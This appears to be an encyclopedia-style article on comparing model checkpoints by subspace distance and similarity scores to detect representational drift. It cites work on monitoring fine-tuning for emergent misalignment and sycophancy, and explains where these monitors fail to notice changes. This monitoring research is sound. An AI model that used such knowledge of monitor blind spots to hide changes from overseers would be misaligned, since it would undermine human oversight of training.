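# Measuring subspace distance between model checkpoints to detect representational drift

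## Checkpoints, activations and subspaces

Subspace distance measures how much a neural network's internal representations change between two checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training. Researchers run the same inputs through both checkpoints and compare the directions in which their internal activations vary. Much of the recent work studies language models during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a narrower task. Fine-tuning can change a model's representations considerably without changing its test scores, and researchers disagree about what such changes mean.

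A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and passes a new list, its activations, to the next layer. A layer with d activations has d coordinates, which people loosely call neurons, and its activations for one input are a point in d-dimensional space. In the language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, d is 3,584 or 4,096.

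Training changes a model's weights slightly at every step, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one of those steps. The spacing between checkpoints varies widely across studies. Nghiem and colleagues measured their models every ten steps, which gave 13 checkpoints for each short run. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) followed OpenCoder-1.5B through pretraining, the long first stage of learning from raw text, at 35 checkpoints between 4 billion and 2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

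### What happens between two checkpoints

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers by adjusting its weights so that each next token of the example becomes more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank additions to them (Choudhary, Saxena and Roy, 2026, *OASIS*). It can be combined with either method. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the addition is the product of a 4,096 by r matrix and an r by 4,096 matrix. With r = 16, the value Nghiem and colleagues used in their main experiments, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The value of r limits the rank of the change to each weight matrix, but it has no fixed relation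 to the number of directions in which the layer's activations vary.

Domain shift is a change in the kind of data a model is trained or used on, as when a model trained on encyclopaedia articles starts to receive customer complaints. It can alter the activations without any change in the weights. Yang writes in *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* that such shifts silently degrade deployed language models.

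The usual way to check whether any of this did damage is a behavioural test, such as a benchmark score or a graded answer, which looks only at a model's outputs. Such tests can miss changes inside the model. In their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out that two models with similar outputs may have quite different activations. If their outputs differ, their activations must also differ at some layer, unless the final output layer alone explains the difference.

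### From a probe set to an activation matrix

Comparing two checkpoints requires running both on the same inputs, called the probe set, because otherwise a change in the activations might come from the inputs alone. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained an image network on a series of classification tasks and, after each one, ran it on the same held-out images from the first task.

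Running a probe set of n inputs through a checkpoint and recording one layer produces an n × d activation matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each of the layer's d neurons. Each column holds one neuron's responses to all n inputs. In an example from *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA* (Raghu, 2017), 50 images yield 50 numbers for each neuron.

A language model produces a separate list of activations for every token in a prompt, so one must also decide how to turn these lists into rows of the matrix. Nghiem and colleagues keep only the last token of each prompt. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, averages over the tokens. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) gives each token its own row, so n is the number of tokens, not prompts. These choices produce different matrices from the same model and text, and there is no reason to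 expect them to give identical distances.

### Finding the subspace

Take a toy layer with three neurons and a probe set of four prompts. Two prompts ask about code and two about medicine; within each pair one is polite and the other curt. Suppose the activations are these:

- polite, code: (7, 6, 5)
- curt, code: (7, 4, 5)
- polite, medicine: (3, 6, 5)
- curt, medicine: (3, 4, 5)

Plotted in three dimensions, the four points are the corners of a horizontal rectangle at height 5, because the third neuron's activation is 5 for every prompt. The long side separates the topics and the short side separates the tones. Although three numbers describe each prompt, the prompts differ in only two directions.

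Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds such directions when there are thousands of neurons and no picture to look at. The procedure first subtracts the average activation, here (5, 5, 5), from every row, so that only the differences between inputs remain. It then factors the centred matrix X into three parts:

X = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are mutually perpendicular directions in the layer's space. The points spread out most along the first, and each later direction captures the most of the remaining spread. The singular values, on the diagonal of Σ, measure the spread along each direction. A direction's share of the variance is the square of its singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. U gives each input's position along the directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) gives the same directions.

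The toy layer has singular values 4, 2 and 0. Their squares are 16, 4 and 0, so topic accounts for 80% of the variance, tone for 20% and the third direction for none. The first k directions span a k-dimensional plane called the activation subspace, and k is its rank. With k = 2, the subspace is the table top.

In real layers, the later singular values shrink without reaching zero, so the analyst has to choose how many directions to keep. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps the smallest number that covers 90% of the variance, up to a maximum of 50. It decomposes the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations, so these are the main directions of change, not the subspace of either model. On the toy layer, a 90% threshold keeps two directions, while an 80% threshold keeps only one and leaves tone out of the comparison.

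The subspace moves during ordinary fine-tuning. Choudhary and colleagues tracked it between successive training steps while fine-tuning the open language model Llama 2 7B on grade-school mathematics problems. The movement, averaged over all layers, never fell to zero. This mattered to them because they wanted to save memory by storing activations in compressed form, and a subspace computed once at the start becomes outdated.

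Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) did much to popularize comparing a network with itself across training. In *SVCCA*, they compared layers during training with their final state and found that those nearest the input generally settled first. Their subspaces lie in a space with one axis per input rather than one per neuron, which matters when applying a formula.

### Three ways for activations to change

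Suppose we fine-tune the toy model and run the same four prompts through the new checkpoint. The table shows three possible changes, each on its own, and the values three common measures would give. Overlap is the mean squared cosine of the principal angles, which describe how far one subspace is tilted from another. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the relations among the same inputs are in two checkpoints.

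| | Before | Average moves | Subspace tilts | Inputs rearrange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, code | (7, 6, 5) | (7, 6, 6) | (7, 5, 6) | (7, 6, 5) |
| Curt, code | (7, 4, 5) | (7, 4, 6) | (7, 5, 4) | (3, 6, 5) |
| Polite, medicine | (3, 6, 5) | (3, 6, 6) | (3, 5, 6) | (7, 4, 5) |
| Curt, medicine | (3, 4, 5) | (3, 4, 6) | (3, 5, 4) | (3, 4, 5) |
| Distance the average moved | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap (k = 2) | – | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
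| CKA | – | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |

When the average moves, the whole rectangle rises by one unit without changing shape or orientation. Centring removes this shift, so it affects neither overlap nor CKA.

When the subspace tilts, the sheet of paper swings up from the table to stand on its long edge. Topic stays on the first neuron, but tone moves from the second neuron to the third. The old and new planes share one of their two directions, so the overlap is one half. A right angle keeps the arithmetic simple, but a tilt of a few degrees is the same kind of change. CKA stays at 1 because the distances between prompts are unchanged and CKA is invariant to rotation. This invariance is sensible for two separately trained networks, where the numbering of the neurons is arbitrary. It is more debatable between checkpoints of one run, where the numbering is preserved. A later layer that relied on neuron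 2 for tone now receives a constant 5 from it, and loses the tone signal unless its own weights have changed to match.

In the last column, the curt code prompt and the polite medical prompt have swapped places. The four points form the same rectangle in the same position, so their average and subspace are unchanged, and the swap is visible only when the points are labelled by prompt. The long side of the rectangle now separates the prompts by tone, and the short side separates them by topic. The polite code prompt is now closest to the polite medical prompt instead of the curt code prompt. CKA falls to 0.47, but overlap does not change.

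In practice, fine-tuning mixes all three kinds of movement, and published measures differ in which they detect. Nghiem and colleagues track the first kind by following the average activation over 115 neutral prompts. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports how far the average activation moves, and separately reports how far the main directions of the weights rotate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies models for satellite and other geographic data, pairs CKA with a score for each input's movement, because CKA can stay high while individual points move a long way. It also counts effective dimensions to detect when a representation collapses onto fewer directions. A claim that a model "drifted by 10%" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

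### Two senses of representational drift

The phrase "representational drift" comes from neuroscience, where its meaning is stricter than is usual in work on fine-tuning. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze and turn left or right depending on the color of the first stretch of wall. The mice performed the task stably for weeks while the team imaged the same neurons in the posterior parietal cortex day after day. The task depends on that region, since silencing it in other mice cut their success rate from about 85% to just above chance. On a given day, about 29% of active neurons carried information about the trial type, but only about 2% of neurons did so on every day the team could identify them.

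*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) reanalyses the recordings and reports that 60% of the neurons strongly tuned to a place in the maze changed their tuning within two weeks, and 80% within 30 days. A single linear formula fitted to several days could still recover the animal's position from the population's activity, though less accurately than a formula fitted to each day. So in neuroscience, drift means that the neurons carrying a memory or a skill change while the behaviour stays the same.

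Some machine-learning work keeps that condition. When training on new tasks included stored examples of old ones, Si and Qin's image network continued to classify the first task's pictures well, even as its activations on those pictures moved further from the original with every task. Wilam tracked the 5% of neurons that responded most to each of 169 pieces of Python grammar, and all 169 groups were still changing membership at the last checkpoint. The model's loss (its prediction error) could be measured for 16 of these pieces, at places where grammar determines what comes next. Loss there had reached its floor within the first 4% of training.

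More often, researchers drop that condition and use "representational drift" to mean any change in a model's activations on the same inputs from one checkpoint to another. Raju, for instance, measures drift between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which are meant to behave differently. Drift in this broader sense does not imply that behaviour changed or that it got worse.

Neuroscientists also have to deal with inputs that change between sessions, a problem that a fixed probe set removes. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, had fourteen adults look at the same pictures over several weeks and found that their gaze shifted steadily from session to session. When the researchers fed gaze-weighted versions of the pictures to an artificial network with frozen weights, its activations drifted too. Some of the apparent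 drift in the brain may therefore come from changes in input.

Researchers hold three views on how useful drift measurements are. Raju treats change in the overall geometry of a model's activations as an early warning of degradation. Nghiem and colleagues measure only movement along directions tied to traits such as harmlessness and power-seeking, since benign fine-tuning can also move activations a long way. Tonmoy (2026), in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, argues that geometric measures detect change but cannot show whether it was harmful without further information.

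## How the distance between two checkpoints is measured

Comparing two k-dimensional subspaces takes k angles, called principal angles. Most subspace distances combine these angles into one number, each in a different way. CKA and similar scores use the full activation matrices instead. For the same pair of checkpoints, a subspace distance can indicate near-total change while CKA indicates almost none.

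### Computing the principal angles

The calculation has five steps.

1. Run the probe set through both checkpoints and record the same layer each time. This gives two n × d activation matrices.
2. Centre both matrices.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of each centred matrix and keep the first k columns of V. Call them V₁ for the earlier checkpoint and V₂ for the later one. The columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so they form an orthonormal basis of the activation subspace.
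4. Multiply to get V₁ᵀV₂, a k × k table. The entry in row i and column j is the cosine of the angle between direction i of the earlier checkpoint and direction j of the later one.
5. Compute the singular values of this small table. They lie between 0 and 1, and their arccosines are the principal angles θ₁ to θₖ.

Many papers call the two bases U and V and write their product as UᵀV. Subscripts are clearer here because U already stands for the input side of the decomposition X = UΣVᵀ.

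Step 5 is needed because a subspace has no preferred axes. Suppose that in the toy layer tone overtakes topic as the direction of greatest variance, but the plane stays the same. V₁ then lists topic first and V₂ lists tone first. Comparing the columns in order would wrongly give two right angles. The table of cosines has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, so both singular values are 1 and both principal angles are correctly 0.

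The smallest principal angle is the angle between the two closest directions, one from each subspace. The next is the angle between the closest such pair perpendicular to the first pair, and so on until there are k pairs.

For a worked example, start with the toy layer's original plane, with topic on neuron 1 and tone on neuron 2. Let topic stay put while the tone direction tilts 60 degrees towards neuron 3:

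V₁ = [(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0)]

V₂ = [(1, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 0.866)]

V₁ᵀV₂ = [1, 0; 0, 0.5]

The singular values are 1 and 0.5, so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. One angle must be 0 because two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space always share a line. In a layer with thousands of neurons, all k angles can reach 90 degrees.

### From k angles to one number

The table gives the usual summaries and their values in this example (∑ denotes a sum over the k angles).

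| Measure | Formula | Value for 0° and 60° | Identical subspaces | Perpendicular subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | (1/k) ∑ cos²θᵢ | 0.625 | 1 | 0 |
| Projection distance | √(∑ sin²θᵢ) | 0.866 | 0 | √k |
| Normalised projection distance | √(1 − overlap) | 0.612 | 0 | 1 |
| Geodesic distance | √(∑ θᵢ²), in radians | 1.047 | 0 | (π/2)√k |
| Mean angle | (1/k) ∑ θᵢ | 30° | 0° | 90° |

Overlap can also be computed without the angles, by squaring the entries of V₁ᵀV₂, adding them up and dividing by k. Projection distance uses the matrix P = VVᵀ, which projects any point onto the subspace. It is the size of the difference between the two projection matrices, divided by √2. Geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path between the two subspaces through the Grassmannian, the space of all k-dimensional subspaces.

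*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports overlap, mean angle and projection distance. *Fisher-IRG* (Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) uses geodesic distance and normalised projection distance. Projection and geodesic distances both grow with the subspace rank k, so values at different ranks are not comparable. Dividing by √k removes the growth that comes from the number of directions, but not the effect of including different ones.

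The summaries also disagree when some directions turn more than others. Suppose k = 10. In one model, nine directions stay fixed and the tenth turns by 90 degrees. In another, all ten turn by 18.4 degrees. Both models have an overlap of 0.9 and a projection distance of 1. Geodesic distance is larger for the first model (1.57 versus 1.02), but the mean angle is larger for the second (18.4 degrees versus 9). These two kinds of change could have quite different causes, and the full list of angles distinguishes them with no extra computation.

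Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to repeat itself more or less often, and to be more or less sycophantic (inclined to agree with whatever the user believes). They did each with SFT and with DPO. In the DPO run that increased repetition, the mean angle from the base model was 3.59 degrees. If every direction had turned by that amount, the overlap would have been 0.996. It was 0.960, so some directions must have turned much further than others.

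Averaged over the four combinations of behaviour and direction of training, overlap with the base model was 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO, with mean angles of 25.07 and 7.64 degrees respectively. These figures describe selected neurons rather than a whole layer. Wang and colleagues used a classifier to pick out neurons associated with each behaviour, 26 for repetition and 92 for sycophancy in this model, then built the subspaces from those neurons' standardised activations.

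The meaning of an overlap depends on the size of the space. Two unrelated k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space overlap by k/d on average. This chance overlap is 0.002 for ten directions among 4,096 neurons, but 0.35 for nine directions among 26. An overlap of 0.7 is therefore weaker evidence that two subspaces are related in the smaller space.

Tanvir and Zhong found a normalised projection distance of 0.998, close to the maximum of 1, between two 16-dimensional subspaces of the same layer of the language model Mistral. They found one subspace from the directions in which activations moved, and the other from the directions to which the model's predictions were most sensitive. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional Mistral layer would be √(1 − 16/4,096) = 0.998 apart, so by this measure the two methods agreed no better than chance.

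### Neurons or inputs

All the distances so far compare columns of V, which are directions in a space with one axis per neuron. The columns of U are patterns across the probe set, in a space with one axis per input. Principal angles can be computed between subspaces of either space, and it is not always clear which space a paper uses. The two comparisons have different requirements and can give different results.

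Comparing subspaces of the d-dimensional neuron space requires both models to share coordinates, so that axis 17, for example, is the same neuron in each. Checkpoints of one model meet this condition, but separately trained networks do not, and models of different widths cannot. The inputs can differ between checkpoints. The calculation is still valid if V₁ comes from 500 legal prompts and V₂ from 800 medical prompts, but the resulting principal angles would mix the effect of training with the effect of changing the prompts.

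When comparing subspaces of the n inputs, each row must represent the same input in both matrices, so row 17 in one must match row 17 in the other. The neurons can differ in order, number and meaning. If a data loader shuffles the prompts before the second run, this comparison is invalid, but a comparison of neuron directions is unaffected.

Wang and colleagues followed Llama 3.1 8B through training by comparing subspaces of its selected neurons. They also compared 23 models from four families, whose neurons don't correspond to one another, so for these they ran matched examples through the models and used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to compare activations across those examples.

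The right-angle tilt of the toy layer cut the overlap between neuron subspaces to 0.5. Tone still separates exactly the same prompts, so the subspaces of input patterns are identical and their overlap is 1. For checkpoints of one model, comparing neurons can therefore reveal a change that comparing input patterns cannot.

### Scores for whole activation matrices

In the formulas below, X and Y are the centred activation matrices of the earlier and later checkpoints, with rows in the same order. ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M.

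**CCA** looks for a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

ρ₁ = max over a, b of corr(Xa, Yb)

It then looks for the next most correlated pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has d canonical correlations. The score is their mean or the mean of their squares:

mean squared CCA = (1/d) ∑ ρᵢ²

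The canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces of input patterns. Mean squared CCA is therefore the same as the overlap formula, except that it uses U₁ᵀU₂ instead of V₁ᵀV₂ and keeps every direction.

CCA does not change when an invertible linear map transforms either set of activations. The argument for this property, which Klabunde and colleagues trace to Raghu and colleagues, is that a following linear layer could undo any such map. But CCA can miss real changes. In the toy layer, it equals 1 for the moved average, the tilt and the rearranged inputs. CCA is also uninformative when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs. For example, a weighted sum of 4,096 columns can usually reproduce any pattern across 1,000 prompts, so CCA returns 1 for almost any pair of checkpoints.

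**SVCCA**, the version that Raghu and colleagues introduced, first reduces each matrix to the directions that hold most of its variance, usually 99%, and then applies CCA:

SVCCA = mean canonical correlation of X̃ and Ỹ

where X̃ and Ỹ are the reduced matrices. Cutting the small directions avoids the worst of the problem with too many neurons. Those that survive the cut still count equally, whatever their variance.

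**Procrustes distance** rotates or reflects one cloud of points to match the other as closely as possible and measures what remains:

Procrustes = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*)

Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The right-hand expression can be computed without searching for Q. In the toy layer, the distance is 0 for the tilt and 2.83 for the rearranged inputs, because even after the best rotation, one rectangle is long in the topic direction and the other is long in the tone direction.

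The neurons in two checkpoints of one model already correspond, so one can also compute ‖X − Y‖ directly, without the rotation. For the tilt, the distance is 2.83 without the rotation and 0 with it, so the whole change was a rotation. For the rearranged inputs, the distance is 6.32 without the rotation and 2.83 with it, so a rotation accounts for part of the change.

**The rank correlation of pairwise distances** is a form of representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. It lists the distance between every pair of inputs at each checkpoint, then compares the order of the two lists:

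RSA = Spearman correlation of the n(n − 1)/2 distances in X with those in Y

A score of 1 means that the pairs of inputs, ranked from closest to farthest, are in the same order at both checkpoints. The rearranged toy inputs have a score of 0.5. Rotating the whole layer doesn't affect the score if distance is Euclidean, but it can if distance is based on the correlation between two inputs' activations, as in the original method.

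**Linear CKA** uses dot products between inputs where RSA uses distances:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator measures how closely the similarities between inputs match across the two checkpoints, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. A version of RSA with an added centring step is equivalent to CKA, according to *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025).

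### Why CKA gives large directions so much weight

Kang and colleagues write CKA in a form that makes its relation to CCA plain. Let uᵢ be the input patterns of X and λᵢ the squares of its singular values, which are proportional to the variances. Let wⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. The tables of dot products between inputs are then

XXᵀ = ∑ᵢ λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ and YYᵀ = ∑ⱼ μⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ

and CKA's numerator, ‖XᵀY‖², equals the trace of XXᵀYYᵀ. Substituting the sums gives

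CKA = ∑ᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · wⱼ)² / √(∑ᵢ λᵢ² × ∑ⱼ μⱼ²)

Each term (uᵢ · wⱼ)² is the squared cosine of the angle between two input patterns. Mean squared CCA adds up the same squared cosines without the λ and μ weights.

The toy layer's squared singular values are 16 for topic and 4 for tone, and they swap after the inputs rearrange. The numerator is therefore 16 × 4 + 4 × 16 = 128 and the denominator is 16² + 4² = 272, which gives a score of 128/272 = 0.47.

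Because each weight is a product of two variances, a direction with 100 times the variance of another counts 10,000 times as much when both checkpoints share it. Take a layer in which one direction has variance 100 and ten more have variance 1 each. Fine-tuning leaves the large direction alone. The ten neurons that carried the small directions fall silent, and ten previously silent neurons take up new patterns, uncorrelated with the old ones and again with variance 1. Then

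CKA = (100 × 100) / (100² + 10 × 1²) = 10,000 / 10,010 = 0.999

At rank 11, only one of the eleven directions is preserved, so the overlap is 1/11 ≈ 0.09. Mean squared CCA over the eleven active directions is also 0.09. The layer would appear almost unchanged if measured by CKA, but almost completely changed if measured by the overlap.

Procrustes distance falls in between. It weights each direction in proportion to its variance rather than the square of its variance, so the large direction counts 100 times as much as a small one. If both matrices are first scaled to size 1, the distance is 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.41.

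Both CKA and overlap are correct here, since the large direction holds 91% of the variance and ten of the eleven directions are new. Which measure is more useful depends on what the small directions represent. If one of them separated harmful requests from harmless ones, losing it could matter a great deal but would barely change CKA. The overlap of 0.09 would be a false alarm if the small directions were all noise. The overlap also depends on the choice of rank. A rule that keeps 90% of the variance would keep only the large direction and give an overlap of 1.

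The overlap can also be high when CKA is low, as it was when the toy layer's inputs changed places. A larger probe set widens the gap. Shuffling the activations of this eleven-direction layer at random among 1,000 inputs leaves the overlap at 1 at every rank where the subspace is well defined, but CKA averages about 0.001.

Ordinary fine-tuning would not scramble a layer this thoroughly, but milder scrambling is plausible. A model could start placing some medical prompts where it used to place legal ones, using the same directions as before. A subspace distance would not detect this change, however far the representations of individual prompts moved.

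### What leaves each measure unchanged

The table summarises which changes each measure cannot detect, and its entries for the whole-matrix scores draw on Klabunde and colleagues' survey. The last column covers the case where inputs change places but the directions in use stay the same.

| Measure | Rotating all activations | Multiplying all activations by a constant | Moving the average | Rearranging inputs within the subspace |
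|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap and the other subspace distances | Changes, unless the subspace maps onto itself | Unchanged | Unchanged if centred | Unchanged |
| CCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged if a linear map produces the rearrangement |
| SVCCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | As CCA, if the same directions survive the cut |
| Linear CKA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes |
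| Procrustes distance | Unchanged | Changes, unless both matrices are scaled to the same size | Changes, unless centred | Changes |
| Rank correlation of Euclidean distances | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes if the order of the distances changes |

When comparing checkpoints, the most important difference between measures is whether they detect rotation. The whole-matrix scores are unaffected by rotation, while a subspace distance detects it but discards information about individual inputs. Reporting a subspace distance alongside CKA or Procrustes therefore covers more than two scores of the same kind would.

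None of these measures accounts for how the rest of the network uses the activations. Tanvir and Zhong showed that movements of nearly equal size can have very different effects on a model's output. They edited sentences in two ways, one that preserved the meaning and one that changed it, and paired edits of the two kinds that moved a layer's activations by nearly the same distance (within 10%). The edit that changed the meaning altered the model's predictions at least twice as much as the other edit in 5.8% of the pairs for a Llama 3 model and 24.1% for Mistral.

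Those movements came from changing the input to a frozen model, not from training, but they still show that Euclidean distance in activation space doesn't reliably indicate how much predictions change. Subspace distances are even less directly related to the output, because they don't measure how far the activations for any particular input moved.

### Following a whole training run

With more than two checkpoints, the sequence of subspaces forms a path. Number the checkpoints from 0, the base model, to T, and let d(s, t) be the chosen distance between checkpoints s and t. Wang and colleagues use projection distance to define four quantities, which work with other distances too:

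- distance from base: d(0, t)
- step-to-step distance: d(t − 1, t)
- path length: the sum of d(t − 1, t) from t = 1 to T
- excess path length: path length minus d(0, T)

If a model's subspace tilts 60 degrees and then tilts back, its final distance from the base is 0, but its path length, measured by geodesic distance, is 2.09 radians. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not detect this movement.

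*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) defines tortuosity as path length divided by the distance between the endpoints. The ratio equals 1 for a direct route and rises as the route becomes more roundabout. The paper does not treat a direct route as better, since a detour may reflect intermediate features that the model needs before it can learn the final ones.

A small excess path length in projection distance is not evidence that training wandered, because even a path that never changes direction can produce one. Suppose the toy plane tilts steadily in one direction from 0 to 20, 40 and finally 60 degrees. Each step has a projection distance of sin 20° = 0.342, so the path length is 1.026. The distance from base is sin 60° = 0.866, which leaves an excess of 0.160. This happens because projection distance measures a straight-line shortcut across a curved space, and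 several short shortcuts add up to more than one long one. Geodesic distance follows the curve, so the excess for the same path is 0.

Path length also depends on how often one saves a checkpoint. If the same run had saved only its first and last checkpoints, the excess would have been 0 by either distance. Adding checkpoints in between reveals more of the small reversals, and the measured path can only stay the same or get longer. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* therefore repeats every test of path length with some checkpoints left out. Path lengths from Nghiem and colleagues' closely spaced checkpoints would not be comparable with those from Wilam's widely spaced ones, even if both came from the same measure.

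In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026), "speed" means the distance between the subspaces of adjacent layers in one finished model, and "curvature" describes how the path through those subspaces bends from layer to layer. The mathematics is much the same as for comparing checkpoints, but these terms describe change across layers rather than change during training.

Step-to-step distance and distance from the start are most informative together. In *AC/DC on a Budget*, Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues (2026) used both to study a training method that alternates between dense phases, in which every weight trains, and sparse phases, in which most weights (90% in this experiment) stay at zero and only the rest train. After every epoch (one pass through the data), they ran a small image network on the same training images and compared its leading 2, 3, 5 and 10 activation directions in one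 layer.

During dense phases, the subspace drifted well away from its starting point, but the subspaces from consecutive epochs still overlapped substantially, so the change was gradual. During sparse phases, the subspace stayed much closer to its starting point. Nittala and colleagues did not centre the activations, so part of the drift may come from a shift in their mean rather than in the directions along which they vary.

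Wang and colleagues measured overlap with the base model at intermediate checkpoints as well as at the end of training. Overlap stayed high throughout DPO, while SFT lowered it early on. At the resolution of the saved checkpoints, this rules out that DPO first moved the subspace away and later brought it back, a possibility that the final overlap alone left open. When they ran DPO on a model that had already been through SFT, the subspace did not return to that of the base model, and final overlaps were between 0.60 and 0.72.

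### Does the subspace ever settle?

The drift that Choudhary and colleagues found throughout the fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B is a step-to-step distance at the finest possible spacing, a single training step. Their formula is

drift(t) = √(1 − ‖VₜᵀVₜ₋₁‖² / k)

which is the normalised projection distance under another name. It also stayed above zero when they trained two much smaller Llama models, with 130 million and 350 million parameters, from scratch on web text. In those runs the drift fell during an initial phase and then levelled off above zero. They conclude that the activation subspace keeps evolving and does not converge to a fixed set of directions.

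The measurements are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear. OASIS, their method, uses the activations produced during training, so each step uses a new batch of examples instead of a fixed probe set. Two batches give somewhat different subspaces even if the weights do not change. Choudhary and colleagues do not report this noise floor, so readers cannot tell how much of the levelled-off drift came from the model and how much from the batches. A fixed probe set would remove this noise, because an unchanged model run on the same inputs gives a distance of zero, apart from rounding.

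The method's performance provides some indirect support. OASIS stores only the part of the activations that lies within the current subspace and updates that subspace slightly at every step. On the mathematics problems, with k = 32, it reached 39.1% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for full fine-tuning, and used about half the memory. Recomputing the subspace from scratch at intervals gave lower accuracy at every interval tested.

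If outdated directions were the only problem, recomputing them often enough should have closed the gap. Choudhary and colleagues also blame noise in subspaces computed from single batches, which OASIS reduces by combining information over many steps. The comparison therefore supports continuous tracking as an engineering choice, but it does not separate real movement of the subspace from noise in the estimates.

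### Rotations of weights are a different object

Some papers that report "rotation" during fine-tuning apply singular value decomposition to the weight matrices instead of the activations. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a test of generalisation. In an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy under the changed rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of the SFT run and then declined, while accuracy under the original rule kept improving.

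To find out what had changed, Jin and colleagues decomposed the weight matrices of the final SFT model and restored parts from the earlier checkpoint, which generalised better. Restoring the singular vectors, which are the directions, had a much larger effect than restoring the singular values, which barely changed accuracy under either rule. In the Llama model, restoring certain groups of singular vectors recovered some of the lost generalisation, although Qwen 2.5 7B was less sensitive.

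This is stronger evidence than a correlation between distance and accuracy, because the team intervened on the directions and observed the result. But these are directions in the weights, which don't depend on any input. An activation subspace depends on both the weights and the probe set, so the weight directions can change when the activation subspace doesn't, and vice versa. If fine-tuning alters how a weight matrix treats a direction that no probe input uses, the weights rotate but the recorded activations stay the same. A layer with unchanged weights will also produce different activations if its input from an earlier layer has changed. An angle of 20 degrees between weight directions therefore doesn't determine the angle between activation subspaces.

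## The view that overall drift gives early warning of damage

A benchmark shows damage only after a model has started to give worse answers, and only on the tasks it covers. Some researchers think activations show damage earlier, because the pattern of distances and directions among them starts to break down while the model's answers are still good. If so, a team could compare each new checkpoint's activations with those of a trusted checkpoint and intervene when the distance between the two grows.

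Such a check would be easy to run. It needs inputs but no correct answers, which helps in fields where nobody has built a benchmark. A few hundred inputs are often enough, so a team could repeat it at every checkpoint. Because it covers a layer's activations as a whole rather than a single task, it might catch damage that nobody expected. For these reasons, Raju argues for monitoring models continuously after deployment.

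There is some evidence that representations change before performance falls during training. *Monitoring Neural Training with Topology* (2026) tracks a "collapse index" based on the shape of the cloud of activations. In two sentence encoders (models that turn a sentence into a single list of numbers), the index rose about four to five epochs before performance fell. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) attached a simple clustering model to an image network and tracked the ratio between how sharply it separated the activations and the critical sharpness at which separate clusters can first form. When the network's representation gradually collapsed, this ratio changed eight epochs before accuracy did. Both signals describe the structure of one checkpoint rather than the distance between two, but they rest on the same idea that changes in a model's representations can give early warning of damage.

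### The Geometric Canary

Raju's *The Geometric Canary* makes the most detailed case that drift between checkpoints gives early warning of damage. Its measure, Shesha, is 1 minus the rank correlation of pairwise distances described in the previous section. It uses cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two prompts' activations, instead of Euclidean distance.

Raju first applied it to 23 pairs of models from 11 families, with 0.14 billion to 7 billion parameters. Nearly every pair was a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Each model processed four sets of 50 prompts: factual statements, descriptions of scenes, requests for explanations and casual conversation. Mean drift in the final layer was 25.1% by Shesha and 12.9% by CKA, and the gap varied with the type of prompt. The gap was much wider for the two Llama pairs, at 34.0% by Shesha and 6.5% by CKA.

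These results show that instruction tuning rearranges a model's representations, but not that drift warns of damage, because Raju did not measure accuracy for these pairs. Some of the drift may also come from the inputs. Raju wrapped the prompts in a chat template wherever a model had one, so a base model and its instruction-tuned version may have received different prompts. Drift was still 10.6% in the one pair that involved no instruction tuning, Pythia-1B and a version trained separately on de-duplicated data.

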